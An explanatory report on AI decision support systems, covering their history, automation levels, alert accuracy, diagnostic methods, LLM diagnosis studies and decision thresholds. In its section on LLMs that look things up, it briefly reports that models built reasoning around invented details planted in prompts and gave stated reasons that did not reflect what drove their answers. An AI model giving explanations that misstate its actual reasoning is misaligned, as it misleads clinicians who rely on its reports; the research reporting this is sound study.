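# AI decision support systems: how they diagnose problems and rank actions, and the risks of automating decisions

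## What is an AI decision support system?

An AI decision support system is software that gathers evidence about a situation, works out what is probably wrong, and proposes and ranks actions for a person, who decides what to do. Hospitals use these systems to spot patients who are getting worse, benefits agencies to pick out claims to investigate, armed forces to nominate targets, and engineers to trace faults in factories and computer networks.

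A nurse on a night shift sees a banner beside the name of a patient who had bowel surgery two days ago. It shows a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and suggests a blood test for lactate and a call to the doctor on duty. The software did four tasks to produce that banner. It gathered evidence (temperature, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results) from the electronic record. It made a diagnosis by matching the evidence to sepsis more closely than to pain or blood loss. It proposed actions, such as repeating the measurements in an hour, testing the blood or starting antibiotics at once. It then evaluated the actions and ranked the test and the call highest. The nurse looks at the patient and decides what to do. Many working systems do only some of these tasks. For example, a plain sepsis alert gives a score and leaves the rest to the staff.

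### From Simon's stages to language models

This division into tasks predates the software. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, split decision-making into intelligence, design and choice. He used "intelligence" in its military sense, to mean searching the surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice is selecting one. Gathering evidence and diagnosing are part of intelligence, proposing actions is part of design, and evaluating them is part of choice, though a support system ranks the options and leaves a person to select one. Simon added that the order is only rough, because each stage can contain decisions of its own. For example, a nurse who doubts a blood pressure reading has to decide whether to repeat it before she can diagnose anything.

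Managers began using computers to help make decisions in the mid-1960s, when several people could first share one machine and get answers while they waited. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* treats a 1966 experiment by Michael Scott Morton, then a doctoral student at Harvard, as the turning point. Marketing and production managers planned the output of laundry equipment using a light pen and a 21-inch screen connected by modem to two mainframes. The managers still made the plan themselves, using models that the computer ran.

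Scott Morton then worked with Anthony Gorry on the paper that gave the field its framework. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) sorted decisions by how far someone can write down rules for them. A fully structured decision has rules for all three of Simon's stages. Their example is simple stock control: when stock falls below a set point there is a problem, a formula gives the quantity to order, and the order follows automatically. In an unstructured decision, such as whether to buy another company, a computer can do little more than supply data and display it well. They saw the most promise in decisions between these extremes, where one or two of the stages cannot be reduced to rules and need a manager's judgment.

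Their working paper used the term "management decision systems". According to Power, "decision support system" first appeared in the version a management journal published later that year, though Averweg, in *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, credits the term to Peter Keen in the late 1970s. Keen and Scott Morton's 1978 textbook fixed its meaning as computer aids that are useful in such decisions, while the manager's judgment remains essential.

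Gorry and Morton also saw that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves over time. Re-ordering stock had once been skilled work for a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better on average for standard items. They expected building support systems to speed up this shift, because an analyst who wants to help a manager has to write down how the manager decides, and a machine can eventually do whatever an analyst can write down. This did not worry them, because they thought ten more problems would be waiting for every one solved. But a system that begins as support may still lead to automation, even if nobody planned it.

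Clyde Holsapple added the word "intelligent" to "decision support system" in his 1977 doctoral thesis at Purdue University. In 1981, he, Robert Bonczek and Andrew Whinston published a book on how AI could be used in decision support. By then, AI included expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written down by human experts. The first was DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, and it led to MYCIN, which helped physicians diagnose blood infections. Power notes that by 1992, 29 expert-system "shells" (reasoning programs to which buyers added their own rules) were on sale for IBM's personal computers alone.

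Another approach uses probabilities. *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) describes a 1968 design in which people judged how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one hypothesis over another, and a computer combined their judgments using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In a large simulation, the system combined the evidence better than human operators did. Risk scores, which estimate how likely an outcome is for one case, now mostly do without the human judgments too. Instead, a program learns from thousands of past patients or claims how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

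Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, allow a decision support system to read the free text of case notes, which earlier scores largely left out, and to write a diagnosis and a plan in sentences. LLMs used as agents can also retrieve more records and run other programs before answering.

*Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems* (Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi, 2026) reviews 90 studies and orders the designs from simplest to most elaborate. The simplest gives only an answer, such as whether a scan shows disease. The second adds an explanation or a confidence score, and the third lets the user correct the output, which can then be used in later training. The fourth adds explicit decision logic, which scores possible actions and turns a prediction into a ranking or a plan. In the most elaborate design, a coordinating program breaks a request into subtasks and picks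 a tool for each. With such a system, a city official rerouting buses around roadworks could describe the closures, answer questions about priorities and receive a ranked set of plans.

Of the 48 studies that described a definite design, 18 used explicit decision logic, 9 had a coordinating program, and the three simpler designs had 7 each. Fanfani and colleagues single out only two that used LLMs as agents. These counts are a better guide to what journals publish than to what hospitals or offices use, because the search ended in October 2025 and looked for papers about human involvement, so it would have missed systems that had none.

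### From information to automated decision

Power and colleagues trace how the early idea of a "decision system" split into decision support and decision automation. In this report's terms, a decision support system informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes, and an automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Software that approves loans, sets prices or trades shares by itself makes automated decisions. (The law draws the boundary in its own way.)

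*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, set out a scale of automation that engineers still use. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the ten-level version. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first and tells people less and less about what it has done, until at level 10 it ignores them.

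The low end of the scale has no level for a screen that shows a risk score but suggests no action, even though such a screen gives some help. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with this by separating four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A sepsis score is highly automated in the first two functions and hardly at all in the others. The table applies the scale to the nurse's case.

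| Position on the scale | Level for the decision itself | What happens on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | The screen shows a risk score and the readings behind it |
| Recommendation | 2 to 5 | The screen shows possible actions, or a single one, and the nurse approves or declines |
| Default with a veto | 6 | The order for a blood test goes out in ten minutes unless the nurse cancels it |
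| Automated decision | 7 to 10 | The order goes out, and the nurse finds out afterwards or not at all |

A system that acts by default unless a person vetoes it is hard to classify. For example, an order might go through unless a nurse cancels it within ten minutes. A person has judged the case if the nurse considers the patient and lets the order stand, but the decision is automated if she is busy in another room the whole time, even though the screen had a cancel button.

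Writers on oversight describe the same range by the human's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and an action follows. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives examples from clinical trials. A person is in the loop when software picks out candidates for a trial and a researcher checks the selections. A person is on the loop when software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and hands over those it cannot interpret, while someone monitors its performance and steps in when needed. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and can withdraw it from use, but usually sees no individual cases.

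That last role is close to what Kandikatla and Radeljić call "human in command". But their example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the software's predictions of safety risks in a trial, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. Papers on this subject use these terms loosely, so it is safer to ask of any system who looks at a case before the decision takes effect and what that person can do about it.

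Even a clear answer about who makes the decision describes only formal authority. Suppose that the hospital's sepsis banner is officially a recommendation, that nurses must write down a reason if they ignore it, and that they follow all 400 banners over a winter. The patients would have received the same treatment if the nurses had had no power to refuse. In practice, whoever set the score that triggers the banner made all 400 decisions months earlier. That person also decided that patients who scored just below it would trigger no banner, and perhaps nobody went to look at them.

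Complete agreement does not prove this, since the nurses may have examined every patient and had good reason to agree each time. Proving it would require knowing whether they would have refused a bad recommendation, which a count of how often they agreed does not measure.

### Measuring an alert

Three common measures describe how accurately a system flags cases. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system flags. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

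In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. The system flags 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. Of the 950 patients without sepsis, it correctly leaves 855 unflagged, so its specificity is 90%, but it wrongly flags the other 95. Staff therefore see 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 30%.

On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same system, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, flags 8 of the 10 and also 99 patients who are well. Positive predictive value falls to about 7%, or one correct alert in thirteen. The share of false alerts rises as the problem gets rarer, and a vendor who quotes only sensitivity and specificity leaves out that share, which is what the nurse will notice most. Changing the cut-off does not solve this, because a lower one catches more sick patients but also flags more who are well,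 and a higher one does the reverse.

### What supporters claim and critics fear

The case for these systems rests largely on speed, consistency and coverage, and much of it predates the technology. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what machines and people each do better. According to the list, which Cummings reprints, machines are faster and better at consistent, repetitive work, while people get tired but are better at recognizing patterns. That human advantage can no longer be taken for granted. Cummings adds that people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes. A program can check every patient on every ward all night, which no hospital could hire enough staff to do. Fanfani and colleagues add that AI can search more options than people would and can reduce the need for experts in routine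 work.

Supporters also hope that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing its engines. The captain judged that he could not reach an airport and decided to land on the river, while the flight software trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best gliding speed, which pilots find difficult to hold.

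Much of what critics fear comes from these same properties. A program with a faulty rule, or one that learned from unrepresentative records, repeats its mistake in every similar case at every site that has installed it, whereas a tired doctor's mistakes are scattered and a colleague may catch some of them. The program's results can also look orderly enough that nobody checks them. Cummings calls optimisation programs brittle because they weigh only the factors their designers thought to include. Fanfani and colleagues list bias, invented content and unsettled liability for errors among the dangers of AI advice.

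The other large fear is that nobody will answer for the outcome. A vendor trained the sepsis model, a committee chose the cut-off, the hospital wrote the protocol and the nurse pressed the button, so each can blame someone else. Keeping a person in the loop may only decide who gets blamed. Kandikatla and Radeljić pass on a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians, and even patients, take the blame for failures that began in software they could not examine.

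## How does it get from data to a diagnosis?

To diagnose a case, a program needs a link between what it can observe and what might be wrong. Experts can write this link as rules or disease profiles. Engineers can supply a blueprint of the machine, and statisticians can supply probabilities or fit a score to thousands of past cases. An LLM uses what it learned from its training text and the documents it looks up. Many systems combine these methods, but each method has different requirements and fails in different ways.

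### Rules and disease profiles

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, held about 500 rules from infection specialists. According to one rule, a round bacterium that takes up Gram's stain and grows in chains is probably a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test for streptococcus, it found the rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions. If neither other rules nor laboratory results could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.

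Each MYCIN rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly its conditions counted for or against its conclusion. When two rules favoured the same conclusion, the second factor was multiplied by the difference between 1 and the first, then added to the first. For example, factors of 0.7 and 0.4 combined to 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. If the doctor was half sure of a condition, the rule counted half as much. In a blinded comparison on ten meningitis cases, published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's drug choices acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of five Stanford faculty members.

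Certainty factors are not probabilities, although they look like them. The two rules combine to 0.82 whether they use separate facts or the same fact described twice. A certainty factor also leaves out how common each organism is, unless the expert considered that when choosing the number. If the rules do not cover a disease, the program can only offer the nearest one they do cover.

At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built a program, INTERNIST-I, to cover nearly all of internal medicine. It stored profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed the disease's findings and gave each finding two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. A disease gained points for the findings it explained and lost points for expected findings that the patient lacked and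 for important findings that it left unexplained. The program then asked questions to separate the leading disease from its close rivals, and accepted the leader once its score was far enough ahead.

In 1982 the Pittsburgh team tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. The program found 25, the patients' own doctors 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal 35. By then the project had taken fifteen person-years. A consultation lasted 30 to 90 minutes, the program did poorly with patients who had several diseases at once, and it never became more than a research tool.

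### Updating a probability

Bayesian updating starts from how common a problem is and revises that figure with each piece of evidence. Suppose that 5% of the pumps in a plant have a bearing fault, which is odds of 1:19. A vibration alarm sounds on 80% of faulty pumps and 10% of healthy ones, so it is eight times as likely when there is a fault. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds, which go from 1:19 to 8:19. Eight in 27 is about 30%. (The sepsis alerts in the last section had the same rates, and 40 of 135 were correct.)

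Suppose a second sensor also gives a warning, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds of a fault become 32:19, a probability of about 63%. This is correct only if the sensors are independent, meaning that among faulty pumps, and also among healthy ones, one reading doesn't help predict the other. If the second sensor is another display wired to the same probe, the probability stays at 30%. Most real pairs of sensors partly overlap. A program that multiplies their ratios as if they were independent produces a probability that is too extreme, and each additional overlapping sensor increases the error.

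The method needs a base rate for every possible fault and the likelihood of every finding under each one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers built expert-level programs of this kind for kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Anthony Gorry, who later classified managers' decisions with Scott Morton, was one of the pioneers in the 1960s. The programs did not spread widely, largely because experts had to supply so many numbers by hand.

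### Working back from a blueprint

In 1987 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out a general theory of diagnosis that needs no record of past failures. A program based on the theory starts with a description of how a device's parts connect and how each behaves when it works, and uses this to predict the device's readings. If a reading contradicts the prediction, at least one of the parts that prediction depends on must be faulty. Reiter called such a group of parts a conflict set.

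A diagnosis is then a set of parts that includes at least one member of every conflict set. If those parts are faulty and all the others work, the description and the readings no longer contradict each other. Reiter kept only the minimal sets, in which removing any part would bring back a contradiction.

Suppose one pump feeds two pipes, each with a valve and a flow meter, and both meters read low. The conflict sets are {pump, valve 1, meter 1} and {pump, valve 2, meter 2}. The pump is in both sets, so a faulty pump alone explains both low readings. Otherwise each pipe must have its own fault, which gives four more diagnoses, such as {valve 1, meter 2}. If each part independently has a 1% chance of failing, the pump is about 100 times as likely as any one pair. If the second meter had read normally, a faulty pump alone would not have explained the readings, because it would have reduced the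 flow in both pipes.

This method can find a fault nobody has seen before, but it relies on the blueprint. If one pipe leaks into the other, the blueprint doesn't show that connection, so the program will identify working parts as faulty. The number of possible sets also doubles with every part added. In medicine, the larger obstacle is that nobody has a complete enough blueprint of a patient.

### Scores learned from past cases

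To build a learned risk score, the designers collect past cases, mark the ones that turned out to have the problem, and choose which readings to use. The program then adjusts a weight for each reading until the scores fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. For a new case, the simplest kind of score multiplies each reading by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Because the program fits all the weights together, it can adjust for two sensors that mostly repeat each other, which avoids some of the double counting in the pump calculation.

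The labels on past cases matter as much as the readings. If a hospital's records show sepsis only where a doctor wrote it down, the score learns to predict which patients doctors will record as having sepsis. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised count as healthy examples, though an alert would have been most useful for them. A score also needs many examples of the problem, which rules out most rare diseases and new kinds of fault.

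### LLMs that look things up

An LLM system that retrieves documents first combines the patient's notes and results into text. A search program then finds passages in guidelines, journals or older records that are close in meaning to the case. The LLM receives these passages with the notes and writes a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with reasons. It may request another search or check its draft against the sources. Nobody has to write rules or choose readings in advance, so one model can take cases from almost any specialty.

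But the answer depends heavily on what is in the notes. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* against letting LLMs triage patients without a clinician. They cite experiments in which researchers planted an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease in the prompt, and models built their reasoning around it in 50% to 82% of cases. In another test, a plausible falsehood in the question cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Retrieval only partly solves this, because a search that starts from a false detail can return sound sources about the wrong disease.

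An LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite research in which information missing from the explanation drove the decision. They also cite evidence that explanations make physicians more willing to agree with a diagnosis, even though some explanations contain errors.

### Choosing the next test

A system can also work out which question to ask or test to run next. The value of information is how much better the outcome will be, on average, if the decision is made after the result is known instead of before. A test is worth doing when this value exceeds the test's cost.

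Suppose the pump has a 30% chance of a faulty bearing, and opening it costs $2,000 but prevents a $10,000 breakdown if the bearing is faulty. Without more evidence, opening the pump is cheaper than leaving it running, which loses about $3,000 on average. An independent second sensor reads high on 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of healthy ones, which gives the likelihood ratio of 4. A high reading, which happens 38% of the time, raises the probability of a fault to 63%, and the engineer opens the pump, as she would have without the reading. A low reading lowers the probability to just under 10%, so she leaves the pump running, at an average loss of about $950. Over both results the expected cost is about $1,350 instead of $2,000, so the reading is worth about $650.

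If a breakdown cost $100,000, she would open the pump after either reading from the second sensor. That sensor would be worth nothing to her, because a test has value only if some result would change what someone does.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical for a long series of tests, because every result opens up new choices, so many systems look only one step ahead. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) uses a simple rule for an idealised search in which exactly one cause is at work and each check settles one cause for certain. The best order is to start with the cause that has the highest probability divided by the cost of its check, and work down. Suppose a fault has a 50% chance of being a worn bearing, 30% a bent shaft and 20% a loose mounting, and the checks cost $500, $100 and $50 respectively. The rule puts the loose mounting first, even though it is the least likely cause. Checking in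 that order costs $380 on average, against $560 for checking from most to least likely. Real tests, however, can give wrong results and often bear on several causes at once.

The system also has to decide when to stop requesting tests. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) studies this with the records of 1,834 emergency patients who had one of nine causes of abdominal pain. A program requests tests from 12 groups and receives the result that the hospital recorded. If the hospital didn't run the test, the program gets a blank, and the request still counts against it. This allows a fair comparison of stopping rules on the same patients, but old records cannot show what would have happened if doctors had ordered different tests.

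### A system that pays for its tests

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft combined diagnosis with the choice of tests. They turned 304 NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into a game that starts with two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn the player asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. An LLM with the full case acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only if the player asks for it. If a player orders a test that the journal did not report, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because a blank would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

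A second LLM scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or more, which means that treatment would be largely the same, counts as correct. Tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023, and each visit for questions costs $300.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth presses for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the output for errors. The table gives results for the panel using o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and for two models that worked without a panel.

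| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, without reference works | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO at its cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with no spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The question was so useful because it cost almost nothing and its answer would decide which tests came next.

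The panel improved accuracy by only a few points over o3 alone. Its main benefit was lower cost, which may come more from the cost-conscious role than from discussion. *CDPR* (2026) trained a single small model to choose examinations, and the model beat panels of LLMs on both accuracy and cost, because each round of discussion tended to add confirmatory tests. The small model's weakest result was on the hardest set of cases, where it scored 30%, compared with 34% for a larger model that ordered more tests.

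The comparison with physicians drew the most criticism. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, that 21 generalists are too few to represent the profession, and that the journal picks its cases because they are atypical. Nori and colleagues concede much of this. They banned searching because the cases are online, and they accept that a generalist would send many such patients to a specialist. The physicians also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the table's AI figures cover all 304, though the system did about as well on the newest ones. I think the most serious gap in the evidence is that every patient in the set was ill.

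 With no healthy patients among the cases, nobody can calculate how often the system would diagnose a disease that is not there.

In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, physicians could use reference works, which addressed part of the criticism. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the 304 cases and generalist physicians scored 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases from a hospital database, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. So neither the lack of reference works nor the choice of unusual cases explains most of the gap. But *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports the objection that another AI looked up the answers in existing records, which is easier than getting them from a patient. According to *Microsoft develops AI tool that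 can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the researchers will next test MAI-DxO on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### How accurate are LLMs on their own?

Another of the strongest tests came from the same Boston hospital. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave o1, an OpenAI model since superseded, the records of 76 emergency patients as they stood at three points in their care. Two attending physicians worked from the same records, and two others graded all the answers without being able to tell which were o1's. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. There it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care,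 the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%.

The earlier o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 NEJM cases and put it first in 52%. It did not do significantly better than physicians or GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

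Models had a similar lead over physicians on more ordinary cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored plans for diagnostic tests on 149 primary care cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus averaged 90.3, a specialised system called Doctorina 89.4, Gemini 72.1, and physicians 66.9. The gap between Claude Opus and Gemini was almost as large as the gap between Claude Opus and physicians. Bokov and colleagues also found large differences between models when they compared eight on second opinions for NEJM cases. GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every measure.

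Rare diseases may be an exception. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that, according to its title, found that LLMs have not matched the accuracy of traditional rare-disease tools.

Taken together, these results make it hard to deny that good LLMs diagnose written cases better than most generalist physicians do. Getting the facts from a patient is a different task. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,298 members of the public, in which three older LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the full description. When people described the problem to the models themselves, the figure fell below 34.5%, and they did no better than people without AI. Newer models may ask better questions, but a high score on finished case notes cannot establish that. (Whether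 doctors diagnose better with an LLM to help them is a separate question, with trials of its own.)

### Calibration, missing data and change

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the problem occurs, so that about 30 of every 100 pumps rated at 30% have a fault. A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a program halves every probability, the ranking stays the same, but a pump with a 30% chance of a fault is now rated at 15%. With the costs above, an engineer should open any pump with more than a 20% chance of a fault, so she would wrongly leave this one closed.

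People are often poorly calibrated too. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with 553 clinicians who had estimated the chance of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the model's, and for heart disease, the model's estimate after the test was substantially closer to the reference figure than theirs.

Calibration is harder when data are missing. A blank on a chart may mean that a result was normal, that nobody ran the test, or that the patient never mentioned the symptom. The reason for a blank can also be evidence, since doctors tend to order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis. A program that replaces the blank with an average value loses this evidence, but one that learns from blanks may fail in a hospital that tests everyone.

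LLMs are particularly weak at detecting when they have too little information to make a diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches, in which researchers cut the patient's history from complete to 20% complete. The share of cases in which a model identified that there was too little information to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not grow. A doctor with so little information should consider more possibilities and ask whether the pain came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

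A well-calibrated system can lose its calibration after deployment. If better lubrication makes bearing faults rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false, as on the ward with less sepsis, but a program that uses the old base rate will still show a 30% chance of a fault. If the plant instead moves its pumps to a floor that shakes, and the alarm then sounds on 20% of healthy pumps, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 4 and the true probability of a fault falls to 17%. In a hospital, a new laboratory machine or a change in how staff code diagnoses can also make the system's probabilities inaccurate.

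Acting on a program's correct warnings can also distort the data it later learns from. If engineers replace the bearing after every alarm, the records will show many alarms followed by no breakdown. A program retrained on those records may learn that vibration is harmless. Checking for drift therefore requires recording what people did after each prediction, as well as comparing predictions with outcomes.

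### Predicting a problem and explaining it

Vibration predicts a bearing failure because a worn bearing shakes the pump. Bolting the pump down more firmly might stop the vibration, and the alarm, without repairing the bearing. A correlation like this is enough to decide which pump to look at first, but the engineer needs to know what is causing the vibration to decide what to repair.

Model-based diagnosis uses a description of how the system works, which includes causes. A Bayesian model can also include causes if its designers know them. A learned score is based only on patterns in its training records. An LLM can describe a cause fluently, but someone still has to check that description against the patient or the machine.

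A real pattern in the data can mislead, as Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had trained programs to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, to help decide who could safely go home. One program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients as urgent and often sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home based on the program's prediction would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

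## How does it propose and rank courses of action?

A diagnosis still leaves a choice of actions. After the vibration alarm in the last section, the pump had a 30% chance of a bearing fault. An engineer could leave it running, stop it for repair, or open it for inspection. To recommend one of these, a system needs a list of options, an estimate of each one's consequences, and a way to compare those consequences.

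### Where the options come from

Many systems choose from a fixed list of actions. The designers of a sepsis alert might allow only three: repeat the measurements, test the blood or start antibiotics. Clinicians can check every action before the system goes live, but it cannot recommend one that its designers left out.

A system can use rules to build an option that fits the case. Once MYCIN had a list of likely organisms, it looked for a small set of drugs that would cover all of them, excluding any the patient could not safely take.

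A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. Its designers describe each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The search grows quickly, since five possible actions at each of ten steps give nearly ten million sequences. When the results of actions are uncertain, the program needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation that could come up. A simple example is "Open the pump, and repair it only if the bearing is worn."

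Reinforcement learning methods use the consequences of earlier actions to learn a policy for choosing later ones. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews their use for treating sepsis, setting ventilators, scheduling appointments and positioning ambulances. In scheduling, giving one patient an appointment can make another wait longer, and a program that ranks each patient's options separately does not account for this delay.

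An LLM can propose options that nobody listed beforehand. It can also omit a standard treatment or suggest one the hospital does not offer, so its proposals need checking before anyone ranks them.

### Expected utility and the decision threshold

The standard way to compare options under uncertainty is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. For each action, the program multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The action with the highest total ranks first. If all the outcomes are costs, the action with the lowest expected cost ranks first.

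Suppose a faulty pump will fail if it keeps running, and a failure costs $60,000. Stopping the pump for repair costs $10,000 whether or not it has a fault, and a perfectly accurate inspection costs $3,000.

| Action | Cost if there is a fault | Cost if there is none | Expected cost at a 30% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| Stop for repair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inspect, then repair if needed | 13 | 3 | 6 |

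Inspection comes first, although it repairs nothing by itself, because seven times in ten it avoids an unnecessary repair.

Without the inspection, the choice is between acting and waiting. Acting on a case without the problem does net harm H, and acting on a case with it brings net benefit B. If p is the probability of the problem, acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H/(H + B). The ratio H/(H + B) is the decision threshold, p*. For the pump, H is 10, the price of an unnecessary repair, and B is 50, the cost of a failure minus the cost of the repair. The threshold is 10/60, or about 17%, so at 30% the engineer should stop the pump if she cannot inspect it.

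The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this formula into medicine in 1975. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H). This form shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

When a test is available, there are two thresholds instead of one. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advise withholding treatment below a "testing" threshold, treating without a test above a "test-treatment" threshold, and testing in between. For the pump, running on costs 60p, stopping costs 10 and inspecting costs 3 + 10p. Running on is therefore cheapest when p is below 6%, stopping is cheapest when p is above 70%, and inspecting is cheapest in between. If the inspection missed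 one fault in ten and wrongly flagged one sound pump in ten as faulty, the range in which it is cheapest would narrow to between about 9% and 43%.

All these figures depend on costs that someone chose. Even if the chance of a fault stays at 30%, different costs can change the ranking. If a standby pump would take over, reducing the cost of a failure to 12, keeping the pump running would have an expected cost of 3.6 and rank first. If the plant was about to shut down anyway and a repair cost only 4, stopping would cost 4 and inspecting 4.2. An engineer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which costs produced it, and those costs may fall on people who had no part in setting them, a dispute covered in a later section. In hospitals, H should also include the attention that each false alarm takes from staff.

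Because patients also differ in what they value, Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. They also correct a common misuse of the formula that violates its assumption that the probability of a disease is independent of how bad its consequences are. For someone who has already had a blood clot in a vein, the "disease" that treatment should prevent is another clot. Using the risk of that clot as both the probability of disease and the measure of harm counts it twice.

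Djulbegovic and colleagues propose treating the patient's tendency to clot as certain and setting a threshold for the risk of another clot. This threshold is the risk of harm from the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a blood thinner caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, the threshold would be 2.5%. For a patient who minded a bleed four times as much as a clot, it would be 10%. They think double counting and neglect of patients' values may partly explain why doctors' actual thresholds differ so much from the calculated ones.

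### Ranking by several goals

Expected utility puts every outcome on one scale, which is hard when the goals differ in kind. Multi-criteria ranking usually scores each option on each goal, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. Suppose there are three ways to repair the pump. Plan X costs 10 and takes 12 hours, plan Y costs 14 and takes 4 hours, and plan Z costs 16 and takes 6 hours. Nobody should choose Z, because Y is both cheaper and faster. The ranking of X and Y depends on the weight given to time. Y costs 4 more than X but saves 8 hours, so it ranks first if an hour of lost production costs more than 0.5.

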